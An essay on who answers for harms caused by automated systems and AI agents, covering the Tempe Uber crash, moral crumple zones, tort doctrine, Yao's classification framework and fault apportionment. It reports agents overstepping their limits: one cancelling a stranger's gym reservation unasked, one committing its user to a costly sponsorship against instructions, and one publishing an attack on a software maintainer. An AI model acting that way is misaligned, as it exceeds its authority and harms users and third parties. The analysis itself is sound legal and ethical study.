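### The Tempe crash

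Someone who is supposed to watch an automated system and step in when it fails also approves, in effect, whatever they allow to continue. Rafaela Vasquez had this job in an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was in the driver's seat when the car, which was driving itself, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last few seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

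| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's system detected Herzberg, but it never identified her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 seconds | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have been expected to see her |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but held off braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked back at the road |
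| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez began to steer away |

The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her personal phone, which had streamed a television show throughout the trip. They calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact. Her lawyers later said that the phone playing the show was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

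The NTSB also listed failures by Uber that contributed to the crash. The company had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at drivers, even though the ones they did watch had shown 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. The investigators cited research consistently finding that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Vasquez had driven the same route 73 times with the car in control.

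Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). A prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman* (2019). Only the driver, Vasquez, was charged. The charge was negligent homicide, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

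Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the crash to illustrate a general pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because it can result from how people design and regulate a system, even if nobody intends it. Aviation rules, for example, treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the plane then crashes because the handover went badly, the failure is attributed to the pilot under those rules.

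The operator is not always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had not delivered the dose. Elish notes that patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only way of knowing about the error. By the time the press covered the accidents, months of investigation had established that the manufacturer was at fault.

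Vasquez is a less sympathetic example than the theory might suggest. She had a clear duty to watch the road and, on the NTSB's account, enough time to act. Blaming her was fair, but prosecuting only her left out the company that had designed the job. Uber had good reason to expect some drivers to stop paying attention, since it had already caught 18 on their phones. It could have kept a second employee in each car all along. When it resumed testing, it brought the second employee back and installed a camera system that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

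Someone who has just approved fifty safe requests in a row from an AI agent is in a similar position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. If so, a company cannot solve the problem by hiring good reviewers and giving them no further support.

### Explaining someone else's decision

Vasquez could have braked, but some employees have to answer for automated decisions that they cannot change. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. Most of these systems made recommendations or decisions and were not AI agents, but workers could easily face the same problem with agents.

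The doctors in the study made the final decision themselves and could ignore the AI's advice. The bank employees couldn't overrule the software that approved or rejected loan applications, but they had to tell customers the result. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one said. Another had seen two people in very similar situations get different answers, and could only tell the customer, "I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers described bankruptcies caused by medical-insurance problems or natural disasters, where they thought the software had missed something important, but they had little opportunity to add this information or change the result.

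Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record", someone accountable to the customer for a decision that the worker had no authority to make. In Bovens's terms, the customer can question the worker, but the worker can neither justify the decision nor correct it.

The managers had more formal authority, but using it was awkward. A recruiting director said that the AI's recommendation became the starting point, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." An employee in this position may be free to refuse but has to explain every refusal, while agreeing requires no explanation. Over time, many people would probably agree more often than they should, and a record of their approvals would not reveal this.

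The study is small and did not include interviews with employers or customers. Each type of role also came mainly from one line of work, so the differences may have as much to do with banking or medicine as with authority. Still, the bank employees' difficulty is easy to understand without a larger sample, because nobody can give a customer reasons that the software has not supplied.

### Should one person be accountable?

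Many companies respond to these problems by making one named person accountable for each agent. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes advice from MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG to "name a human accountable for every decision". The advice followed a survey of 29 experts. One of them, Simon Chesterman, described the danger of not naming someone: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged."

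There is a good case for naming the person responsible for an approval. An injured person then knows whom to ask, and a manager who expects questions has a reason to look into problems before they cause harm. When several people share a duty, often none of them takes responsibility for it, as the problem of many hands suggests. Naming someone in advance is also fairer than deciding whom to blame afterwards, when the company may be tempted to choose the most junior person involved.

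The objection is that the company may instead choose the most junior person in advance. Putting a reviewer's name on a form is easy, and it can satisfy an auditor or a law that requires human oversight without changing the work. The reviewer with sixty changes an hour would then take the blame for someone else's staffing decision. The same advice from MIT Sloan and BCG also calls for governing the whole system, including its developers and the enterprise that uses it. SmarterArticles points out that companies will find it much easier to produce a name than to do this.

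The proposal can survive the objection if the named person has real control over what they approve. For someone who approves individual decisions, this means:

- authority to change or stop the action, not just to record an opinion;
- enough time and information to understand it;
- a power to refuse without suffering for it.

The last condition matters most when the others fail. If the reviewer can read six changes properly and leave the other 54 waiting, the agents' speed is the company's problem and no longer a reason to approve changes blindly. A reviewer who can do this but approves all 60 anyway deserves much more of the blame. A second approval, like the one AWS normally required for the change that Kiro made, helps only if the second person can also refuse.

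Companies that want the speed could instead make someone responsible for the whole system. This is one of three options Romanchuk and Bondar suggest. The others are to slow the agents down, or to accept that the system makes the decisions and treat the results as the organisation's liability. The system's owner would answer for how many agents run, what those agents can touch, which actions need a person's attention and how often things go wrong, without claiming to have read every change. Himmelreich's commander similarly has full control over whether the aircraft flies but none over which target it picks.

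This seems the best arrangement for large numbers of routine actions, provided the owner is senior enough to reduce the number of agents or withdraw their permissions. An owner without that authority is just another crumple zone, blamed for failures they could do little to prevent. A few decisions, such as deleting a live database, are serious enough to need their own informed approval. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said an agent should check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

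A company can test whether its reviewers actually check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If approval is a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states. A low rejection rate could also mean that the proposals are good, so the paper suggests planting harmless errors in some of them, as Anthropic did with its testers, to see whether reviewers notice. If they don't, the company should consider how many proposals it gives them before concluding that they are careless.

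## The action: when unforeseen steps count against those who delegated

Many of an AI agent's harmful steps never reach a reviewer. The gym agent cancelled a stranger's reservation without asking, so an investigator would find that the user had set the goal but had neither chosen nor approved the cancellation. Philosophers have long discussed a simpler version of this problem, in which people get what they wanted in a way they never intended. Courts have several rules for deciding when someone is responsible in such cases.

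### Getting what you wanted by the wrong route

In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the man below him on the rope. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip and drops the man. The climber's wish caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil separates cases like this from those in which the chain goes wrong after the person has acted. For example, a gunman shoots at someone and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired intentionally, even though he did not kill in the way he meant to.

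Delegating a task to an AI agent resembles the gunman's case because the user deliberately gives an instruction and unexpected events follow. But the gunman wanted someone to die, whereas the gym user wanted a better place in a queue and, as far as anyone knows, did not want to harm the people in it. He did not remove the stranger intentionally, though he may have been careless.

Keil objects to explaining deviant chains as departures from a person's plan, because events nearly always depart from our plans a little, and plans leave out so much detail that an unexpected event often contradicts nothing specific in them. This objection is even stronger with AI agents, because someone who asks for a place in a class and leaves the rest to the software has hardly any plan for events to depart from.

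Perhaps such a person intends whatever route works. Keil considers "stoic" intentions of this kind, in which someone aims at a result and accepts any conceivable incident that helps bring it about. He doubts they exist, because nobody can plan for an event they could not foresee, and because such intentions would blur the distinction between what we do and what merely happens to us. The operator of MJ Rathbun came close to expressing one by telling the agent that almost everything was "fair game". On Keil's view, those words would not make the attack on Shambaugh something the operator intended. They are better evidence of indifference to what the agent might do.

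On Keil's account, a chain is not deviant if the person notices the unexpected event in time and works it into the plan. An AI agent's user often has this opportunity because the agent reports back as it works. If the gym user had heard about the cancellation and asked the agent to remove the next two people as well, he would have adopted the method as his own.

In *Deviant Causation and the Law*, Bernstein (2018) describes a causal chain that runs through somebody else's choice. Assassin A shoots at a victim and misses. The shot wakes Assassin B, sent by a different agency, who kills the victim. A wanted the victim dead, and the victim would have lived if A had not fired, but Bernstein thinks the law should treat A's shot only as an attempt.

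Courts have been inconsistent about whether careless people are liable when their actions cause harm in an unexpected way. Bernstein discusses *Bunting v. Hogsett*, in which a speeding engine driver saw a collision coming, reversed the throttle, shut off the engine and jumped. The collision did not injure Bunting, who was on the other train, but it restarted the empty engine, which then struck and injured him. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court let him recover damages. Bernstein regards this as an exception to a general rule that defendants are not liable for harm that happens in an unforeseeable way, but Britain's highest court took a different view of that rule.

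### The kind of harm and the way it happened

On 8 November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for their tea and left an open manhole in a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, started playing there, and the eight-year-old knocked a lamp into the hole. Paraffin vapour exploded, a flame shot up about 30 feet, and he was badly burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion.

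In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords ruled in favour of a boy who was burned while playing with a lamp. Lord Reid reasoned that the workmen could have foreseen that a boy playing with a lamp might burn himself. They were therefore liable, although the burns were worse than anyone would have expected and happened in a way nobody could have predicted. Lord Reid described the lamp as "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably, a description that would also fit many AI agents.

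The result depends on how we describe the harm. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, counsel for the Post Office's side argued that a thirty-foot flame differed in kind from anything a small naked flame might be expected to cause. Lord Jenkins thought this distinction between burning and exploding too fine. AI agents leave even more room for argument. Almost any harm is foreseeable if we describe it as "misuse of the agent's access", but almost none is if we describe it as specifically as "cancelling the first reservation through an interface that did not check identity".

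A sensible description is one that a careful person might have used when deciding what precautions to take. Nobody can move up a queue unless someone ahead leaves it or falls behind, so when the gym user asked about moving up, he could have foreseen that another customer might lose out, even if he couldn't have said how. If the agent cancelled the reservation before he asked about moving up, as in The Next Web's most detailed version, this kind of harm was harder to foresee from a request to book a class.

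The rule in *Hughes* also applies only to people who were already at fault. The workmen should not have left the manhole unattended, and the judges were deciding how much of the resulting harm they had to pay for. A principal who delegated carefully would not owe damages in negligence merely because they foresaw that the agent might make a mistake.

### When something else takes over

Lord Reid accepted that a new and unexpected factor could sometimes replace the defendant's fault as the cause. He discussed an earlier case in which visitors carrying a tea urn spilled it on some children. In his view, if the ceiling had fallen and upset the urn, the falling ceiling would have caused the scalding, and the manageress's failure to clear the children away would not have mattered.

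Lawyers call such a factor a new intervening act. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of it, which Honoré summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. On this account, someone's conduct stops counting as the cause of harm if a later event explains the harm better, either because that event was abnormal or because somebody deliberately caused the harm. If a man wrongly blocks a path and a walker who has to take a more dangerous route falls into a canal, the man who blocked the path caused the injury. If a passer-by throws the walker into the canal, we would naturally attribute the injury to the passer-by instead. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for the roles of both abnormality and choice.

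Whether an AI agent's surprising step counts as abnormal depends on what people have come to expect. Each published incident makes it harder to say that nobody would expect an agent to use a security flaw as a shortcut. The defence that the step was abnormal might have worked for the first user of such software, but it will get steadily weaker.

It would be strange to treat the agent's step as a deliberate choice, because every step an agent selected for itself would then break the causal chain, and principals would be safest when they left the most to the software. The agent also cannot be held responsible for what it does, unlike the passer-by who throws someone into the canal.

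Even when a human being freely chooses to act, the people who made the act possible can sometimes be held responsible. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders in government custody damaged a yacht, and the House of Lords held that the government could be liable because preventing that sort of behaviour was part of the custodians' job. Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that a person who intentionally creates the conditions that cause someone else's free action can be fully to blame for it. This would apply to a manager who gave an AI agent a target because the agent could meet it only by cheating, but not to the gym user, who did not set out to get anyone removed.

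A hacker who hides malicious instructions in a web page that the agent reads is much more likely to count as an intervening cause, because the hacker is a person who intends the harm. Even then, a developer who knew about such attacks and did nothing to guard against them might be liable.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that the ordinary rules of causation can apply to AI despite its unpredictability. Courts already deal with comparable uncertainty in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear how much a treatment would have helped the patient recover. Unpredictability can make it hard to prove that better testing would have prevented an agent's mistake, but this does not mean that the developer had no part in causing it.

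Honoré reports that critics find the test of abnormality too vague to decide hard cases. If a careless driver injures someone and a hospital then treats the injury wrongly, these critics would ask who should bear the risk of bad treatment, rather than whether the treatment was abnormal. The law already allocates risk this way for employers, who may have to pay for harm they did not themselves cause.

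### Detours, frolics and a drunken seaman

An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The usual test comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which an English judge told a jury that a master must pay if his servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is on "a frolic of his own". A delivery driver who leaves the route to buy lunch and hits a cyclist has probably made a detour, while one who takes the van to another city for the weekend is on a frolic.

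This test works badly when an employee does something pointless at work. The *Tamaroa*, a US Coast Guard ship, was being repaired in a floating drydock in Brooklyn when a seaman returned drunk from shore leave. He turned some wheels on the drydock wall, which opened valves and flooded tanks on one side. The ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall, and parts of the drydock sank. Turning the wheels did not serve the Coast Guard, but the trial judge in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (Weinstein, 1967) held the government liable for the damage.

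The appeal court agreed in 1968, in an opinion by Judge Henry Friendly. He reasoned that an enterprise cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents characteristic of its activities. The Coast Guard needed its crew to cross the drydock at all hours, and could expect one of them to damage it sooner or later, even if it could not foresee how. If the seaman had instead set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, the government would not have had to pay, because the fire would have had little to do with the risks of keeping a ship in a drydock.

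The defendants in both *Hughes* and *Bushey* were held liable for harm that happened in an unexpected way, but for different reasons. In *Hughes*, the workmen in Edinburgh had been careless. In *Bushey*, the Coast Guard was liable as an employer for a risk that its operations had created, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

### The Davos sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) adapts these rules to AI agents and tests them on an incident from January 2026. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small technology company in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos and asked an AI agent to arrange it. While he slept, the agent looked for people connected with the event, texted them and had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland.

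By morning it had agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, says this went against his original instructions but does not quote them. Heyneman could not afford the sponsorship. When he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

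This case is closer to the philosophers' examples than the gym case is. Heyneman asked for a way into Davos, and the agent found one he would have rejected if it had woken him to ask.

Yao begins with the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared activity. In this theory, people who do something together, such as painting a house, fit their plans around each other's, respond to each other's actions and know that they are working together. Users often behave as if an AI agent could share a plan in this sense, and supervise it less as a result, though Yao does not claim that it can. When harm follows, Yao wants courts to find the point where the agent departed from what its user had authorised.

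There are three main types of interaction in Yao's framework, and one of them, collaboration, has two forms.

| Type | Who decides | Yao's example | Legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls every step | A calculator | Rules on defective products and missing warnings |
| Collaboration, led by the person | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps | The Davos sponsorship | Rules on independent contractors |
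| Collaboration, led by the AI | The AI gives advice and the person acts on it | Lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Autonomous drift | The agent leaves any goal the person endorsed | A companion chatbot that comes to encourage self-harm | Frolic, followed by strict product liability |

The types apply to stages of an interaction, so one incident can include several. Yao would classify a harmful step by asking four questions about the log, the timestamped record of what the user and the agent did.

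1. Did a person set an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had received?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step crosses one if it is irreversible, affects a third party, has legal consequences or takes place outside the user's ordinary environment.

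If the step served the user's objective but the user had not authorised it, Yao calls it an unauthorised means. If the step did not serve that objective, or the agent was pursuing a new final aim that it had never put to the user, the agent had substituted its own objective. The fourth question is for deciding whether the agent should have stopped to ask, not for classifying the step.

An employee who pays a bribe to win a contract for the company has used an unauthorised means, while one who steals from the client has substituted an objective. The classification does not depend on the size of the harm. An agent could use an unauthorised means and ruin its user, or substitute an objective and do little damage.

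### Applying the questions

In the Davos and gym cases, the answers are similar.

| Question | Davos | Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Objective set by a person? | Yes, a speaking slot or meetings | Yes, a place in a class and then a higher place on the waiting list |
| Connected to the harmful step? | Yes, sponsorship was a way in | Apparently, since removing someone moved the user up |
| Within capabilities and permissions? | The agent was able to agree to the payment, but reportedly went against its instructions | The booking system accepted the command, but the user could not authorise it |
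| High-risk step without confirmation? | Yes, a large financial commitment | Yes, an irreversible loss to someone else |

Yao classifies the sponsorship as an unauthorised means, arguing that a general request for access to Davos should not authorise a five-figure payment. The liability of the user, Heyneman, depends on whether he controlled or knowingly approved the agent's method. The companies behind the agent may be liable if they let it negotiate and agree to payments without a spending limit or asking for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly let the agent sign contracts without restriction, he might be partly at fault.

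Andrew Lee, founder of the company that built Heyneman's agent, Tasklet, told the New York Times that people might let a bot draft any number of emails but require it to check with them before sending any. Heyneman's position would be much weaker if he had switched off such a check than if the product had never offered one.

The gym cancellation also looks like an unauthorised means, but the agent described it as a test, which makes this less certain. If the agent cancelled the reservation to move its user up, the step served his objective. If it was instead testing whether the interface checked identities, it may have taken up security research he had not asked for, and on Yao's questions the cancellation could count as a substituted objective. The log might show which purpose the agent stated before it acted, which would be better evidence than its explanation afterwards.

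MJ Rathbun's attack is even harder to classify. Yao thinks the agent moved towards drift when it wrote the attack, because the operator's specific instructions didn't call for it. But the agent's job was to get its fixes into scientific software, and publicly pressuring a maintainer who has rejected one is a recognisable, if nasty, way to do that. As with the exploding lamp, the classification depends on how broadly one describes the objective.

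Whether the agent used an unauthorised means or substituted an objective matters mainly for the developer's liability. The user usually escapes liability for an unauthorised means because the agent was like an independent contractor, and escapes liability for a substituted objective because the agent was on a frolic. After a frolic, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, whereas liability for an unauthorised means depends more on which safeguards were missing and who could have provided them.

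### A contractor with no money

The law distinguishes employees from independent contractors largely by control. A homeowner who hires a roofer specifies the result and leaves the method to the roofer. If the roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, the homeowner is generally not liable. Yao compares the user of an AI agent to the homeowner, because the user states a goal and does not choose which messages the agent sends or what terms it offers.

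The homeowner can fairly avoid liability because the roofer can be sued instead. A roofer has a legal duty to take care, often has insurance, and may lose customers after an accident. An AI agent cannot be sued, so excusing the user removes one defendant without adding another. Yao would instead hold responsible the developer or deployer that gave the agent too much freedom, comparing the developer to someone who gives a contractor dangerous tools and sets no limits on their use.

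Yao's rule works reasonably well for Heyneman, who used a company's product. It works less well for the gym user, whom it makes partly liable because he deployed the agent himself. The makers of OpenClaw give their program away, and someone injured by an agent running on it might find nobody with both a clear duty and the money to pay. Yao acknowledges that identifying the liable party does not ensure that victims are compensated, and that insurance, strict liability or a public fund may serve them better when that party cannot pay.

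The analogy also gives users a reason not to supervise their agents. A homeowner usually lacks the skill to supervise a roofer, but the user of an AI agent can often change a setting so that it needs approval before every important step. If liability depended only on control over the method, a user who left that setting off would be less likely to be held liable than one who turned it on. Yao's approach partly avoids this problem because an informed decision to let the agent run on its own can increase the user's share of the fault. Contractor law offers another answer, because a person who carelessly hires an incompetent roofer can be liable for that choice. By analogy, a user might be liable for choosing an agent with a record of ignoring limits, even if they directed none of its steps.

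### An employee with no private life

The comparison with a frolic has a different weakness, because an employee has a life outside work. A driver who takes the van for the weekend does so for personal reasons, so it seems fair that the driver should pay for any accident instead of the employer.

An AI agent has no private life outside its work. When it pursues something its user never wanted, the new aim comes largely from training and instructions that people or companies supplied, possibly including the user. Saying that the agent acted on its own account therefore doesn't identify anyone who could take over the employer's liability. Yao would hold the developer liable because it built a system that could drift without checking back with the user, but that is an argument about product design and doesn't depend on the idea of a frolic.

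The analogy could also excuse an operator who caused the drift. An operator who gives an agent a combative personality, lets it rewrite its own instructions and ignores its messages should not escape accountability because the agent's final aim was new. The less attention the operator paid, the easier it would be to show that the agent had never raised that aim with them. In the MJ Rathbun case, Yao does consider how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. Those questions are more useful than asking whether the agent was on a frolic.

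*Bushey* suggests that even a human employee's frolic should not always release the employer from liability. The seaman had no work-related purpose for turning the wheels, but the government still had to pay because it had put a crew where such behaviour could sink a drydock.

### Who sets the agent loose

A rival view applies this reasoning directly to AI agents and holds that whoever puts an agent to work should bear the risks characteristic of such agents, even if they could not have foreseen the particular step. Honoré distinguishes two grounds for legal responsibility, causing harm and bearing the risk that somebody or something else will cause it. The rival view relies on the second, so a court would not have to decide whether the agent's choice broke the causal chain, or whether its step was a means or a new objective.

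Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar position using Promise Theory, an approach to systems whose parts make their own decisions. Burgess argues that responsibility lies with whoever receives something and chooses to act on it. A language model may recommend a foolish step, but the agent software does not have to carry it out. The owner of the AI agent therefore has "the ultimate responsibility" for it, and the end user is responsible for using the whole chain.

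In the gym example, this principle also counts against the booking system, which could have refused the request to cancel somebody else's reservation. That seems right, but the principle overstates how much choice people at the end of a chain have. A user cannot refuse a step they learn of only after it has happened, and the stranger, at the very end of the chain, had not accepted anything from anyone. Burgess also allows terms and conditions to transfer responsibility for safe use to the user, except for serious bugs, although he admits that people often agree to them with little thought.

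The argument from characteristic risk is better without this theory of choice. Someone who uses an AI agent benefits from its speed and initiative, and decides where to use it. Agents are now known to go wrong by taking shortcuts, committing their users to unwanted payments and deleting the wrong things. It seems unfair for the user to keep the benefit and leave a stranger to bear the harm from such mistakes.

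Friendly was writing about an enterprise, however, and the user may be one person trying to get into a gym class. A company can spread the cost of occasional accidents over thousands of transactions, while a private user might lose far more than they stood to gain. The company selling the agent is also an enterprise, and misjudged steps are at least as characteristic of its business as of the user's activities. There is a good case for making the seller of a consumer service such as Tasklet bear these risks. Friendly's reasoning applies more directly to a firm that runs agents on its own customers' accounts, because its position is closer to the Coast Guard's.

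It also matters who suffered the loss. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use an automated car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in their treatment. Heyneman was like the driver because he had chosen the agent. The loss was mostly his, and the question was whether he could pass any of it on to the software supplier. The person who lost a place in the gym queue was like the patient, and should not have to prove whether the agent used an unauthorised means or substituted an objective before getting anything back.

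Yao's questions are more useful once the outsider has a claim against someone. If the gym user had to compensate the stranger for the loss, he could argue that the makers of OpenClaw should have made the agent pause before cancelling, and they could reply that he had chosen to let it act without asking. Both would need the log to support their case, while the stranger would only need to show that the user's agent had cancelled the reservation.

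## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer, user and approver

If the gym user compensated the stranger and then asked the makers of OpenClaw to share the cost, a court would have to quantify each side's part in the loss, usually by assigning percentages of fault. Two computer scientists have proposed a more exact measure, though it measures something different.

### How much did each choice matter?

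In *Responsibility and Blame*, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004) use an election to explain degrees of responsibility. If a candidate wins 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have changed the result by switching sides. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused the victory. They therefore count the fewest other things that would have to change before one person's choice alone decided the outcome. If that number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1).

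In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each winning voter has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before a single voter's switch would change the result, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. Anyone whose choice was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0.

The same calculation works for sign-offs. Suppose an AI agent asks some managers for permission to delete a database. They all say yes, and the company's customers lose their data.

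| Approval rule | Other changes needed first | Each manager's degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two managers, both must approve | None | 1 | 2 |
| Two managers, either is enough | One | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three managers, any two are enough | One | 1/2 | 1 1/2 |

Under the first rule, either manager could have saved the data by refusing. Under the second, both would have had to refuse.

These degrees add up to different totals, so they are not shares of a whole. If customers lost $100,000 and a court charged each manager that sum multiplied by the manager's degree under the first rule, it would collect $200,000.

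Chockler and Halpern's measure seems to capture something about how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes research by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, who asked people to judge individual members of groups that played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted the answers better than asking whether each player alone could have changed the result. For companies, the measure implies that unneeded approvals dilute responsibility. If any one of ten managers can approve a deletion and all ten do, each has a degree of responsibility of only 1/10, but if all ten must approve it, each is fully responsible.

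In the gym case, the stranger lost the place because the user made a request, Anthropic's model chose to cancel a reservation, OpenClaw did not pause to ask, and the booking system did not check whose reservation it was. The stranger would probably have kept the place if any one of these had been different, assuming the user would have refused if OpenClaw had asked him. All four parties therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1, which is a good reason to question all of them but does not justify charging one more than another.

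### What the approver believed

A degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, including facts nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern base blame on what the person believed before acting. They work out the degree of responsibility in each situation the person thought possible, then average the results, weighted by how likely the person thought each situation was.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

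Suppose one of the two managers thought there was a 2% chance that the deletion would destroy customers' data, and was certain that the other manager would approve it. If both approvals were necessary, the calculation is:

blame = (0.02 × 1) + (0.98 × 0) = 0.02

If either approval was enough, the manager's degree of responsibility in the harmful case falls to 1/2, and blame falls to 0.01.

Beliefs about a colleague can reduce blame much further. If both approvals were necessary, but the manager expected the other manager to catch nine out of ten harmful requests, the manager's blame is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002. If both managers thought this about each other and neither read the request carefully, both would have almost no blame for a loss that either could have prevented. Two-person approval fails when the approvers rely on each other in this way, so a company should not accept the low figure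 as an excuse.

Ignorance raises a similar problem. A manager who never opened the request and assumed it was safe would have a degree of blame of 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor has no blame for a patient's death when judged by the doctor's actual beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure, and by that standard the blame is high.

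The measure can therefore account for careless ignorance, but only after somebody has decided what the person should have known, which is often the main point in dispute. A reviewer with one minute per request might reasonably see a 2% risk in a deletion where ten minutes of reading would have shown a 60% risk. The reviewer's blame is 0.6 if we hold the reviewer responsible for the missing nine minutes, and 0.02 if we hold the employer responsible.

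### How courts divide the bill

Under comparative fault, a judge or jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the percentages add up to 100. These percentages reflect whether each party's conduct mattered and, unlike degrees of responsibility, how badly the party behaved.

The percentages do not determine what happens when somebody can't pay. In a hypothetical, more expensive version of the gym case, an AI agent cancels a stranger's wedding venue and the stranger loses $20,000. A court finds the user, who has no money, 50% at fault, the booking company 30% and the makers of the agent software 20%.

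| | Each pays only its own share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger receives | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Booking company finally bears | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| Makers of the agent software finally bear | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Stranger finally bears | $10,000 | Nothing |

Joint and several liability lets the injured person collect the full amount from any party at fault. Here the stranger collects it all from the booking company. The company can then seek contribution, which lets a party that has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. It gets $4,000 from the software's makers but nothing from the user.

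The Florida Supreme Court explains in *YH Investments, Inc. v. Godales* that it first allowed contribution between wrongdoers in 1975. It saw no fair reason to divide fault between an injured person and the defendants but not among the defendants themselves. It did not change joint and several liability at that time because the legislature was already working on the subject.

Florida has since abolished joint and several liability for most negligence claims. Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), each party pays only for its own share of the fault, even in claims over defective products, with exceptions for pollution and intentional wrongs. A defendant can also ask the jury to assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit, even someone unnamed, if it can prove that person's fault. If an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose operator was anonymous, deleted a Floridian's files, the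 developer could therefore argue that the operator was mostly at fault, and the victim might never find out whom to sue for that share.

People harmed by their own agents face a further obstacle in Florida, where anyone more than 50% at fault for their own injury recovers nothing in most negligence cases. If a jury found a user like Heyneman 50% to blame for an unwanted sponsorship, he could recover half his loss, but at 51% he would recover nothing.

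### Benavides v Tesla

The best-known recent example of dividing fault between a human and an automated system began on 25 April 2019, when George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

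In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. The jury awarded punitive damages, which punish rather than compensate, only against Tesla.

| | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
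|---|---|---|
| Angulo's damages | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Damages for Benavides's death | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | About $329 million | About $243 million |

Tesla's share of the compensation is therefore about $43 million. McGee's 67% is about $86 million, and Florida's rule prevents the plaintiffs from collecting that amount from Tesla.

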